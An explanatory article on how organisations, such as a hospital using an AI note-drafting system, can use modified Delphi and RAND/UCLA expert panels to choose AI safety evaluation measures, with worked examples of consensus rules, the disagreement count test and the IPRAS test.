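# Choosing AI safety evaluation measures with modified Delphi expert panels

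## Why expert panels are used to choose safety measures

Organisations that build or deploy AI systems need numbers to help them judge whether those systems are safe, and they can usually think of far more than they can collect. One way to choose, borrowed from medicine, is to have a panel of experts rate every candidate and to keep the ones that score well. These panels usually follow a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the rest of the group answered, and then answer again.

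If a hospital buys an AI system that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, its safety staff could count the notes with an error serious enough to harm a patient, those that leave out an allergy, or those with a drug dose that nobody mentioned. They could also track how often doctors sign a draft unchanged, how much accuracy drops for patients with a strong accent, and how many complaints come in. The list can quickly reach fifty measures. Many of them cost money every month because someone has to compare notes with recordings, so the hospital can perhaps keep up only ten and has to choose among them. A company testing a new language model faces the same choice, though its list consists largely of published tests.

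Each item on such a list is a *candidate measure*. An *evaluation measure* is a defined quantity that an organisation collects to judge an AI system's safety. "Harmful errors" becomes a measure only when someone has decided which errors count, who judges them, and how many notes to review.

Even then, the number is a proxy for patient harm, which is what the hospital wants to know about but is harder to count. For example, the share of drafts that doctors sign without changes may go up because the drafts have improved, or because tired doctors have stopped reading them.

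### How long the list can get

The list of published tests for language models is already very long. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) that appeared between 2018 and 2026. Only 7 reached the catalogue's top tier, reserved for community standards and heavily cited tests, and 137 had stale code repositories. Solanke argues that the field is fragmented rather than short of benchmarks, and that people who need to pick one have no principled basis for doing so.

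Names are a poor guide to what these tests measure. Three benchmarks in the catalogue report a "safety score". In one it means that the model leaked no forbidden information, in another it is an equally weighted score for safety towards particular users, and in the third it is a weighted score for medical safety. Measures with different names can also come from the same test. The NESSiE benchmark reports separate figures for safety, helpfulness and both at once, all based on the same paired cases and keyword matching. Someone who picks ten measures by name could therefore skip a useful one because it looks like a duplicate, or use three of the ten on a single test. Solanke did not count how often these problems occur across the whole catalogue, so the examples don't show how common they are.

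Another worry is that benchmark scores may not mean much even when users read them correctly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for risks that the designers had defined in advance. For 166 (79%), the main or only result is a pass/fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those include a principled reason for where the lines are drawn. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

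Yu and colleagues describe the link between these scores and actual harm as a chain of proxies. A designer turns an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts, then turns the model's answers into a number. Part of the original idea can be lost at each step. Halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm users experience, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to that harm.

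They also work through a case in which they try to repair the chain. A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model turns down, and it takes no account of how often people make such requests. So they multiply:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of queries and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying each category's share of queries by its rate of unrefused requests gives roughly 1 unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries, and about 1 in 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints 0.0012 for sexual content, but its own formula gives 0.009.) These exposures differ by a factor of about 800, even though both refusal rates look fairly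 high. This measure still counts unrefused requests rather than people harmed, and it gives a self-harm answer the same weight as any other.

### Why outcome data rarely settle the choice

Choosing ten measures out of fifty by testing which ones predict harm seldom works. To do this, a hospital would record all fifty measures and its injuries for a while, then keep the measures that predicted injuries.

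Serious harms are rare. Suppose one draft note in 10,000 leads to a serious injury. A hospital that audits 1,000 notes then has about a 90% chance of finding no such case. If it processes 100,000 notes in a year, it should expect about ten injuries, but it can count only those that someone notices and traces back to the note. Even ten cases are far too few to sort fifty candidate measures into good and bad predictors.

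A vendor may also replace the underlying model several times during the year the hospital waits, and a measure that tracked harm under the old version may not track it under the new one. Yu and colleagues note that benchmark scores also often vary with the random seed, the wording of the prompt and the version of the evaluator, which is frequently another AI model. They recommend recording all of these exactly, because small changes in a prompt can alter a safety judgement.

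Few benchmarks in the review attempt to tie their scores to an established real-world quantity. MEDFAIR is a notable exception, linking fairness metrics to established measures of clinical performance. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks ground their definitions in an existing framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

More data would not remove every difficulty, because the choice partly depends on values. Someone has to decide how many small errors are as bad as one death. The reviewers faced this problem when they built a demonstration benchmark on how chatbots respond to American adolescents in distress. They designed it to stay close to real exposure, but still used expert elicitation to convert levels 0 to 3 of an existing clinical scale into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Any organisation that chooses measures will rely on somebody's judgement, and a formal panel at least records whose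 judgement it was and how far the members differed.

### From Delphi to the RAND/UCLA method

Medical researchers faced the same shortage of evidence in the 1980s and adapted Delphi, a tool that military analysts had built. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, created Delphi in the late 1940s and early 1950s as part of a classified project, because they wanted better forecasts of social and technological change (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*). In an early exercise, they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer (heise online, *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360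 bombs*).

The first journal account of Delphi came only in 1963, when Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* gave the aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. They sought it through a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. *Delphi* still means repeated anonymous questionnaires in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. Organisers report the result as a statistic, such as the median. Anonymity is meant to keep a forceful or senior person from swaying the rest, and it lets people change their minds without losing face.

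Researchers soon began to change the Delphi method. A *modified Delphi* is any Delphi with changed steps, usually a prepared list of items, a fixed number of rounds and a discussion between ratings. The best-known version came out of a study of health services by RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, in the mid-1980s. Robert Brook, who saw the need for it, worried that some patients were missing necessary operations while others were having unnecessary ones. Clinical trials could not settle which patients needed an operation. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains that trials often did not exist or were not detailed enough to cover the range of patients doctors see. *A Method for the Detailed Assessment of the Appropriateness of Medical Technologies* (Brook, Chassin and colleagues, 1991) adds that investigators often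 run trials under ideal conditions, so doctors must be cautious in applying the results elsewhere.

The *RAND/UCLA method* is a modified Delphi in which panelists rate items from 1 to 9, meet, and then rate them again. It includes a formal test for disagreement. Panelists originally rated whether a medical procedure was appropriate for a patient described in detail. A procedure was appropriate if its expected health benefit exceeded its expected harm by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost. Brook and colleagues applied the method to six procedures, including coronary bypass surgery and colonoscopy.

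The early studies already used panel ratings to measure the quality of care. Researchers reviewed the records of patients who had had a procedure and calculated what proportion had had it for reasons the panel rated inappropriate. *Planning and Reporting Effective Web-Based RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Panels* reports that health researchers have since used the method widely to develop performance measures, and RAND calls it a leading paradigm for quality assessment in medicine. *Development of a quality metric to measure bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation* is a typical recent example. Its researchers drew candidate criteria from a literature search, let panelists propose others, ran two rounds of online questionnaires, and then held a video meeting to discuss the items with low consensus. Most published panels that choose measures for AI also come from health care.

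Panels that choose measures make judgments less directly tied to what happens to patients than the earlier appropriateness panels did. They judge whether a measure is worth having, rather than whether a patient is likely to gain from a treatment.

### Consensus, disagreement and split items

A panel has *consensus* on an item when its ratings meet a *consensus rule*, a numerical condition such as 75% of ratings between 7 and 9. This is narrower than the everyday sense of an agreement that a group reaches by talking. In the RAND/UCLA method, nobody presses the panelists to agree. Fitch and colleagues even object to the label "consensus method", since the aim is to detect whether experts agree.

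*Disagreement* is a spread of ratings wide enough to fail a stated test. Researchers use several such tests, and they differ in how much spread they tolerate. Failing to reach consensus and showing disagreement are separate results, as these invented ratings from nine panelists at the hospital illustrate:

| Candidate measure | Ratings of importance | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that leave out an allergy | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | Consensus that it matters |
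| Average length of a draft | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | A shared middling rating |
| Drafts signed without changes | 1, 1, 2, 2, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 8 | Disagreement |

Nobody on this panel feels strongly about the length of a draft, but panelists disagree about the signed-drafts measure. Five think it is close to vital and four think it is nearly worthless, which the median of 8 doesn't show. They may disagree because each group has in mind a different one of the two explanations for a rising figure. A candidate measure that a substantial part of the panel rates high and another part rates low is called a *split item*.

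The RAND/UCLA method would label both of these measures *uncertain*, because it applies that label to any item whose median lies between 4 and 6 or whose ratings show disagreement, whatever the median. The label may suit a doctor deciding whether to operate, since in either case the panel has no clear advice. For someone deciding what to monitor, however, it groups a measure that interests no one with a measure that half the panel strongly supports. Even the shared 5 is ambiguous, because under the manual's instructions a panelist may give a 5 either when benefit and harm look about equal or when he or she cannot judge the case.

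### Agreement is evidence about opinion

If all nine panelists had rated the signed-drafts measure a 9, the hospital would have learned that nine informed people want to see that figure. It still would not know whether a rise in the figure means better drafts or less careful doctors.

Researchers have disputed how much weight such agreement deserves for about as long as Delphi has been public. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that opinions usually converged from round to round, and that accuracy rose where the experimenters could check the answers. This supports using Delphi for questions whose answers can be looked up, but nobody can look up how important a safety measure is, so a panel's ratings can converge without anyone being able to tell whether they became more accurate. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable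 and scientifically unvalidated. He was assessing the method before the RAND/UCLA version existed, and later researchers tested that version against patient outcomes.

Fitch and colleagues describe a study of heart patients who needed surgery or angioplasty according to a panel's criteria. Those who received the procedure had lower mortality than those who did not, after adjustment for other differences. Fitch and colleagues also describe a natural experiment. In 1984, when only one randomised trial of carotid endarterectomy existed, a panel rated the indications, or reasons, for this operation to clear the main artery of the neck. Six more trials followed over the next 14 years. They confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 indications, which covered about 30% of the operations surgeons performed. They contradicted none, and provided no evidence on the others.

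This record does not transfer directly to AI safety measures, because those panelists were rating treatments and belonged to a profession that regularly sees whether patients recover. AI safety experts have had much less chance to learn which measures predicted harm. They may also agree partly because they all know the same famous tests and rate them highly for that reason. Solanke points out that people who choose benchmarks often go by reputation and headline numbers. AdvBench, one benchmark in the catalogue, gathered more than 2,600 citations without passing peer review.

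Khodyakov and colleagues recommend Delphi for forward-looking questions on which expert opinion is the only evidence, and advise against it where the evidence is strong. By that standard, a panel is a reasonable way for the hospital to pick its first ten measures. The hospital can validate a measure only by comparing it with injuries that occurred, which it can't do until it has started collecting data on it.

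## How a panel turns a long list into a short one

A hospital that wants to cut fifty candidate measures to ten would go through eight steps. Its staff review the literature and draw up the list, word each item, and recruit panelists. The panelists rate the items privately, see how the group rated them, discuss the differences, and rate again. Finally, someone writes an exact definition of each measure the panel keeps. Before the first questionnaire goes out, the organisers have already made many of the choices that shape the result.

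### Drawing up and wording the list

The literature review draws on published studies and existing measures to produce an evidence summary for the panelists to read and a list of candidates for them to rate. Fitch and colleagues want every panelist to work from the same evidence, and they include weaker studies where good trials are lacking. They allow at least six months for the review if nobody has reviewed the subject before. Organisers can save time by narrowing the search, for example to recent articles in English, but this can bias the evidence.

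A list drawn from the literature can also inherit its imbalances. *Assembling a population health management maturity index* found that published work leaned heavily towards one part of its subject, "accountable regional organisation", so it let its experts point out missing items and items whose importance the literature had overstated. A hospital that takes its candidates from published AI benchmarks needs the same precaution, because few of those benchmarks cover anything beyond predefined risks.

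Fitch and colleagues set four requirements for the list. It should cover the whole subject, its items should not overlap, each item should be uniform enough for one rating to fit every case under it, and panelists should be able to finish rating it in a reasonable time. Lists of patient descriptions have run from about 200 items to more than 3,000, but lists of measures can be much shorter. The panel in *Stakeholder input on the CAHPS ambulatory surveys* rated 46 topics from American surveys of patients' experience.

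The panel can choose only measures on the list, so it matters whether panelists can add others. Fitch and colleagues describe a Dutch team that held an extra meeting before the first rating, where panelists discussed which patients, treatments and tests to include. Panelists then disagreed very little in their first ratings, but the team had no comparison panel, so the agreement may have come from an easy subject rather than the meeting.

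Next, the organisers turn each candidate into a questionnaire item with a definition. Without one, a panelist may read "harmful errors in notes" as meaning a wrong drug dose while another thinks of a misspelt name, and their ratings will differ even if they agree about both kinds of error. Khodyakov and colleagues advise organisers to ask the same questions about every item and to try out the questionnaire on a few people who resemble the panelists. The older CREDES checklist, which *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics* reproduces, calls for piloting everything the panel will see, including the evidence summary, and examining how these materials affect the experts' judgements.

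The answer scale also affects the result. Panelists are more likely to appear to agree when they have fewer points to choose from. Labels help if they tie a number to a decision. In the patient-survey study, 1 to 3 meant "not essential", 4 to 6 "optional" and 7 to 9 "required", so the organisers knew that a panelist who answered 5 wanted the topic to be optional.

Khodyakov and colleagues recommend leaving out an "I do not know" option, because panelists can give a best guess and revise it later. This works better for rating importance than for answering practical questions. For example, a specialist in medication errors may have no idea whether the hospital's software records how long a draft stays open. As an alternative, the manual mentions letting panelists skip an item and reporting how many answered it.

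### Choosing the panelists

Organisers usually start with nominations from professional societies, universities and colleagues. For a panel that will meet, Fitch and colleagues suggest 7 to 15 members, enough for some variety but few enough for everyone to speak. They prefer a mix of specialities, partly because doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it higher than other doctors do. The hospital might invite doctors who use the drafts, safety staff, software engineers and patients.

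Fitch and colleagues also suggest asking around about candidates and probably avoiding people who are domineering or have rigid views on the subject. Excluding them makes the meeting easier to run, but it can remove a minority position before rating begins. Organisers of a *policy Delphi*, a variant for exploring a range of opinions, deliberately recruit people with extreme views.

The experts who join a panel and stay may differ from those who decline or leave. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, a recent Delphi study, invited 1,072 experts, of whom 91 completed the first round. The panel for *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* started with 72 members, and 51 completed the third round. Khodyakov and colleagues write that it is not rare for half or more of a panel to drop out. They recommend recruiting more people than needed and keeping the questionnaire short. They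 also advise researchers not to sit on their own panels.

### From the first rating to the second

In the RAND/UCLA method, panelists give their first ratings independently at home, usually without knowing who else is on the panel. They work from the questionnaire, the definitions and the evidence summary. They are asked to use their own judgement rather than guess what other experts would say, and to imagine an average patient, doctor and hospital.

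The instruction to consider an average hospital suits a treatment guideline better than a choice of measures. The software at the hospital that convened the panel may be unable to produce a count that an average hospital can produce easily, so the practicality question should name that hospital. Panelists also make mistakes at this step because they get tired, misread items or skip them.

The organisers then turn the scores into feedback. In the RAND/UCLA method, each panelist receives a sheet showing how many people chose each point on the scale, with their own answer marked. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend adding the reasons panelists gave. They note that many Delphi studies show only the group's answers because ordinary survey software cannot produce individual reports. They also note that panelists rarely remember what they answered weeks earlier.

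Panelists who see only the mean, lowest and highest ratings cannot tell whether the panel is split into two camps or holds a wide range of opinions. The invented ratings for drafts signed without changes (1, 1, 2, 2, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9) show a split, with a mean of 5.4, a low of 1 and a high of 9. Ratings of 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9 give the same three numbers, but they are spread across the scale.

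The discussion starts from this feedback. A RAND/UCLA panel meets for one or two days, and the moderator focuses on items with widely scattered ratings. Fitch and colleagues distinguish "real" disagreement, in which experts hold different views of the same case, from "artifactual" disagreement, which comes from fatigue or misunderstanding. For example, members of a heart panel might disagree about patients with "mild angina" because some are thinking of the mildest class of the disease and others of the next class up. The panel can then split the item in two and rate each part.

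The hospital's panel could split its signed-drafts measure in the same way. One new item might count drafts that doctors sign unchanged within ten seconds, and another might count drafts that they sign unchanged after a longer look. If the two camps had different doctors in mind, their ratings should now move closer together. If the ratings still differ, the disagreement is probably real, and the moderator doesn't push for agreement. The purpose of the meeting is for the panel to learn why its ratings differ, and nobody has to change a score.

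A moderator can easily distort the panel's discussion. Fitch and colleagues prefer a moderator who knows the field but does not specialise in the procedure under discussion. The moderator has a sheet showing each panelist's ratings and should use it tactfully. Asking someone with an unusual score how they would approach the case works better than demanding a justification in front of colleagues. Panelists who meet in person may still defer to a confident speaker.

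Panelists then individually rate every item again, including those on which they have not changed their minds. The organisers apply the consensus rule to these second ratings. Some organisers save time by removing items that met the rule in the first round. Khodyakov and colleagues point out that panelists then cannot reconsider those items in light of others' views, although such reconsideration is the main idea of Delphi.

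### Classical, face-to-face and online panels

Organisers carry out these steps differently in each version of the method. The table compares the usual practice in each, as described by Fitch et al. and Khodyakov et al.

| | Classical Delphi | RAND/UCLA method | Online modified Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Panelists do not know each other's identity | First rating is private, but panelists then meet in person | A message board can keep names hidden; a video meeting cannot |
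| Rounds | At least two, most often two or three | Two ratings, sometimes a third on necessity | Usually two ratings with a discussion between them |
| Discussion | None; organisers pass on written reasons | Moderated meeting of one or two days | Moderated message board or video meeting |
| Can panelists add items? | Yes, in an open first round; the list then usually stays fixed | Organisers prepare the list; panelists can suggest changes and can split or merge items at the meeting | Yes, if organisers include an open round or accept suggestions |

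Many online panels in health research use ExpertLens, a RAND platform that produces the feedback reports automatically and replaces the meeting with a message board. *Informing the Development of a Standardized Clinical Definition of Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome* is a protocol for two such panels. ExpertLens panels typically have 40 to 60 members, far too many for a useful discussion in person.

Members can stay anonymous throughout. *Patient engagement in the process of planning and designing outpatient care improvements* describes a 2014 panel that worked this way, whose organisers cited research suggesting that anonymity makes people more honest and more willing to weigh each other's arguments. Members of a different panel, made up of patients and professionals, later told evaluators that they wanted to know more about the others, such as a patient's age and stage of disease, to make sense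 of their comments.

The online version has a clear advantage for the hospital if junior doctors and department heads will sit on the same panel. The population health study cites earlier research that found online discussion as good as meeting in person. A meeting is still better for rewriting items on the spot.

Whichever version organisers choose, Khodyakov and colleagues advise them to settle several things before data collection starts, including the number of rounds, the consensus rule, whether items may change between rounds, and what happens to items that never reach consensus. They advise against continuing until everyone agrees, since panelists may then give in just to finish. Their advice draws on their experience with more than 40 Delphi studies and on a literature review, but much of it has not been tested in experiments that compare designs.

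Newer guidance mostly concerns reporting. *ACCORD* covers all consensus methods in biomedicine, while *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* presents DELPHISTAR, a guideline specifically for Delphi studies. Both groups used Delphi panels to develop their guidelines. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, researchers have not yet widely adopted any reporting guideline for the method. These guidelines help an organisation record what it did, but RAND's manual is still more practical for designing a panel.

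### Why measures get separate scores

The question "How good is this measure?" combines several judgements. *Importance* is how much the harm or safeguard being measured matters. *Validity* is whether the number reflects that harm or safeguard. *Feasibility* is whether the organisation can collect the number with reasonable effort.

For the hospital, the share of drafts that doctors sign without changes concerns something important, their check on the AI system, and the software can count it at almost no cost. But its validity is doubtful because it can rise for good or bad reasons. The rate of harmful errors is important and probably valid, but expensive to collect. A panelist asked for a single overall score might give both measures a 5, so the organisers would not learn that the first needs a better definition and the second needs funding.

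Fitch and colleagues separate questions for a similar reason. They tell panelists to ignore cost so that doctors first judge whether a treatment works, and patients and payers can join the later decision about funding it. They also ask about necessity separately, because a treatment with a small but almost certain benefit can be appropriate even if it doesn't have to be offered to every patient. Similarly, a measure can be worth having even if it isn't one of the ten that a hospital must have.

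The extra scores take time. A panelist who answers three questions about each of fifty measures gives 150 ratings per round, and Khodyakov and colleagues warn that rating items on several criteria can overburden panelists.

Organisers also have to decide how to combine the scores. If they keep only measures that score at least 7 on every criterion, a low score on any one criterion removes a measure. The measures closest to patient harm tend to be removed for low feasibility, because a person usually has to find out what happened to the patient. Software logs clicks and signatures automatically, so the hospital could end up measuring only those.

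Averaging the scores hides the difference between importance and feasibility. A measure with 9 for importance and 5 for feasibility has the same average as one with those scores reversed. It is better to choose measures on importance and validity first, then use the feasibility scores to plan data collection. For example, reviewers could check 200 notes a month instead of all of them, or the hospital could postpone a measure until its software can support it.

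### The California panel

*Improving Patient Safety in Public Hospitals* (Ackerman, Gourley and colleagues, 2021) describes how five California health systems used a small panel in 2016 to choose measures for outpatient care. All five were safety-net systems, which treat many patients with low incomes or no insurance. The systems wanted to know whether patients heard about test results that required action, and whether anyone was monitoring patients with high-risk conditions.

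The project's principal investigator chose 13 candidate measures in consultation with the chief medical officer of a partner organisation. The candidates came from existing national measures and from PRIME, a programme that ties federal funding to performance. The chief medical officer then presented them to the panel and was also one of its eight members. Two other members are co-authors of the article.

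Unlike in the RAND/UCLA method, panelists discussed each measure before rating any, so they had heard each other's views before giving even their first anonymous ratings. They rated validity and feasibility from 1 to 9. They did not rate importance separately, although one of the four questions that defined validity was about benefits to patients. During a break, the organisers calculated the mean, lowest and highest scores, which the panel then discussed before rating the measures again. A month later, the panel settled the final list in a one-hour conference call.

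The panel dropped two measures as redundant after the first round. Panelists proposed five new ones, but none got enough support. In the second round, 10 of the remaining 11 measures had a mean validity of at least 7, but only six reached 7 on feasibility. These are some of the second-round means:

| Candidate measure | Validity | Feasibility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's report reaches the referring doctor | 8.86 | 7.71 | Adopted |
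| Recommended follow-up after an abnormal mammogram | 8.29 | 5.57 | Adopted |
| Follow-up after an abnormal cervical screening test | 8.23 | 5.79 | Dropped |
| Patients on long-term opioids checked in a prescription-monitoring database | 7.86 | 4.57 | Dropped |
| Medication list checked after discharge from hospital | 7.43 | 4.86 | Dropped |
| Treatment goals recorded for patients with chronic pain | 4.00 | 2.57 | Dropped |

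The panel unanimously adopted nine measures and considered all nine valid, though it had doubts about the feasibility of several. The count of nine includes some that the panel made by dividing a candidate in two. (The article's text mentions one such division and its table marks two, but both accounts end at nine.)

Three of the dropped measures had scored above 7 on validity. The panel dropped the opioid measure because the health systems did not consistently record the database checks. It kept the mammogram measure, even though a strict requirement of 7 on both scores would have removed it. But it dropped the cervical screening measure, which had almost the same validity and slightly higher feasibility. Ackerman and colleagues do not explain why. The panel wanted its measures to match those in PRIME, which may have mattered more than a small gap in the scores.

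Feasibility ratings changed considerably between the two rounds. The mean for checking medication lists after discharge fell from 6.38 to 4.86, while the mean for following up abnormal blood tests in patients on ACE inhibitors, a type of heart and blood-pressure drug, rose from 6.13 to 7.43. Only seven of the eight panelists rated in the second round, but one absence cannot account for changes that large. Some panelists had probably learned from the discussion what other health systems could extract from their records. One site might have laboratory results and appointments in a single system, while another might have to combine several systems or rely on reports from outside clinics.

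These scores were still predictions. The project then wrote data-extraction instructions for the adopted measures, and the article leaves the results of using them to a later publication.

### Writing the exact definition

Specification, the last step, turns the name of a chosen measure into instructions that two hospitals would follow the same way. The instructions state which cases to count, out of what total, over what period and from which records. The California panelists found the total hard to determine for some measures, because they first had to identify every patient at risk.

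Panelists had given high validity scores to a measure of follow-up after an abnormal blood-clotting test in patients on warfarin, a blood thinner. They still had to decide what "appropriate follow-up" meant. One panelist suggested counting only a repeat test. A repeat test is much easier to find in the records, but it does not show that anyone corrected the dose.

The specialist-report measure had a similar problem because nobody could tell whether a doctor had read an emailed referral. One panelist concluded that "the best we can do is to document that the referral email was sent". A health system that followed this advice would count sent emails, but the panel gave its validity rating of 8.86 to a measure of whether the specialist's report arrived.

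The hospital can avoid some of this by writing draft definitions before the first rating. For harmful errors, the draft should also name the version of the AI system that wrote the notes. If a definition still has to change substantially after the vote, the panel should rate the measure again, because the earlier scores were for a different definition.

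## How agreement and disagreement are calculated

After the second round, the organisers have a set of ratings for each candidate measure and need a rule for turning them into a decision. Researchers have not agreed on one. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* cites a review of 126 Delphi studies that found 33 different ways of deciding that a panel had reached consensus. Most such rules need only counting and averaging, but two reasonable-looking rules can give opposite answers for the same nine ratings.

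Two invented measures from the hospital show how this happens. Measure A is the drop in accuracy for patients with a strong accent, and measure B is the number of complaints that patients make about their notes. Nine panelists have rated the importance of each:

| | Ratings | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 1, 2, 2, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 8 | 6.33 |
| Measure B | 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | 7.11 |

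Six panelists think A is close to vital and three think it is nearly worthless, so A is a split item. No panelist opposes B, but none gave it a 9.

### Cut-offs on the median and the mean

A simple consensus rule keeps every measure with a median rating of at least 7. Measures A and B both pass, and A ranks higher. If the organisers apply the same cut-off to the mean, A fails and B passes.

The median of nine ratings is the fifth when they are sorted, so A's three opponents could all change their scores to 7 and the median would still be 8. The mean uses every rating, but it doesn't show how many people object. If one of the panelists who gave B an 8 had given it a 1, B's mean would drop to 6.33, the same as A's, although B would have one opponent and A has three.

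Webbe, Allin and colleagues (2023), in *How to reach agreement*, examined how much this choice matters. They used ratings from two Delphi studies in child health, one on general newborn care and one on gastroschisis, a birth defect in which the intestines lie outside the body. Each study cut a long list of possible outcomes to a core set that every clinical trial in the field should report, much like cutting fifty measures to ten. They ranked the outcomes by mean rating, by median rating, and by the number of participants who gave a high score. The rankings correlated at 0.92 or more, and Webbe and colleagues concluded that the choice makes little difference.

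Rankings by mean and by median agreed most closely at the top of the list and differed more further down. The 95% limits for the gap between an outcome's two ranks were about 21 places either way. The final round of each study had 87 or 114 outcomes, so a hospital that sets its cutoff near the middle of a list could well select different outcomes depending on which ranking it uses.

### The RAND/UCLA classes and the count test

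Fitch and colleagues combine the median with a test for disagreement. An item without disagreement is appropriate if its median is 7 to 9 and inappropriate if its median is 1 to 3. Every other item is uncertain.

For the hospital, "appropriate" would mean a measure is worth collecting. With an even number of panelists, the median can fall between two classes, at 3.5 or 6.5. Organisers usually put such an item in the higher class, so 6.5 counts as appropriate. Fitch and colleagues point out that this favours doctors' freedom to act. When the items are measures, the same rule favours a longer list. The alternative is to put both values in the uncertain class.

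The usual test for disagreement is a count of the ratings at each end of the scale:

| Panel size | Disagreement: ratings in 1–3 and also in 7–9 | Agreement: ratings outside the third that contains the median |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | At least 3 in each | At most 2 |
| 11 to 13 | At least 4 in each | At most 3 |
| 14 to 16 | At least 5 in each | At most 4 |

*A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* describes these as the most widely used definitions. A has three ratings in the bottom third and six in the top third, so it shows disagreement and is classified as uncertain despite its median of 8. It only just meets the test for disagreement, and would be appropriate if one opponent had given it a 4 instead of a 2. B has eight ratings in the top third and none in the bottom third, so it is appropriate either way.

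An item can also show neither agreement nor disagreement. Ratings of 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 have a median of 7, but three of them lie outside the top third, and agreement allows at most two. The item is still appropriate because nobody rated it in the bottom third. The classes depend only on the median and the presence of disagreement. Fitch and colleagues say that researchers rarely use the definition of agreement.

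RAND researchers settled on three out of nine after trying stricter and looser definitions. Under one early version, a single 1 and a single 9 counted as disagreement. Another version excluded the highest and lowest ratings and required a 1 and a 9 among the remaining seven. Only one panelist gave A a 1, so A shows disagreement under the first version but not the second.

The researchers also treated the count as a statistical test, to extend it to other panel sizes. Suppose only 10% of comparable experts would rate a measure in the top third. The chance that three or more out of nine panelists would do so is about 5%, so three such ratings are fairly good evidence that more than 10% of experts would. The same reasoning applies to the bottom third. RAND set the limit for this chance at 10%, which means a panel of 15 needs four ratings in each of the top and bottom thirds. The table, which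 a group of European panels later adopted, requires five.

Fitch and colleagues were not satisfied with the table either. Three ratings are 38% of a panel of eight but 30% of a panel of ten, so the larger panel meets the threshold for disagreement more easily. This could matter to the hospital if two panelists drop out between rounds.

### The IPRAS test

Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid wanted a test that worked for any panel size, gave a continuous number instead of a count and let users move the cut-off. They found that their new test was also less sensitive than the count test to the boundaries between 3 and 4 and between 6 and 7. Fitch and colleagues illustrate this with a panel of 12 that gave an item six ratings between 1 and 3, four ratings of 6 and two in the top third. Half the panel was against the item and the other half leaned towards it, but the count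 test does not classify this as disagreement because it requires four ratings in the top third.

Their test compares the spread of the middle ratings with a threshold, the interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry, or IPRAS. It uses the 30th and 70th percentiles, which are the points that roughly 30% and 70% of the ratings do not exceed. The calculation runs as follows:

1. spread = 70th percentile − 30th percentile
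2. centre = (30th percentile + 70th percentile) ÷ 2
3. asymmetry = distance between the centre and 5, the middle of the scale
4. threshold (IPRAS) = 2.35 + 1.5 × asymmetry
5. The item shows disagreement if the spread is larger than the threshold.

For the panel of 12, the 30th percentile is 2.3 and the 70th is 6.0, so the spread is 3.7. The centre is 4.15, which is 0.85 away from 5. The threshold is therefore 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.85, or about 3.63. The spread is slightly larger, so the item shows disagreement.

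The threshold rises for lopsided ratings because the same spread means different things in different parts of the scale. Suppose the percentiles are 3 and 7 for one item and 5 and 9 for another, a spread of 4 in both cases. On the first item, a sizeable group rejects the measure and another supports it. The centre is 5 and the threshold is 2.35, so the spread exceeds the threshold and the item shows disagreement. On the second item, most of the panel ranges from indifferent to enthusiastic, which is a difference of degree. The centre is 7, which raises the threshold to 5.35, so a spread of 4 does not count as disagreement.

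Some algebra shows what the adjustment amounts to. When the centre lies above 5, an item shows disagreement only if

30th percentile < (5.15 + 0.25 × 70th percentile) ÷ 1.75

If the 70th percentile is 7, the 30th must be below 3.94, and if the 70th is 9, the 30th must be below 4.23. So when the upper percentile is in the top third of the scale, the lower one must be about 4 or lower, close to the bottom third. The reverse holds for ratings with a low centre. This condition is close to the count test's requirement that about a third of the panel be at each end of the scale.

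The Madrid team chose the values 2.35 and 1.5 for IPRAS because they best reproduced the results of the count test on panels of 9, 12 and 15. In a first check on 5,566 items from six data sets, the two tests differed on 96 items, or 1.7%. IPRAS alone found disagreement on 75 of these, and the count test alone on the other 21. IPRAS therefore matches the count test closely, but this doesn't show that either test identifies the disagreements that matter. Fitch and colleagues report that researchers who looked closely at the differing cases thought IPRAS made more sense. The items were all medical treatments, and the tests might differ more often on a list of safety measures if panelists were split on more of them.

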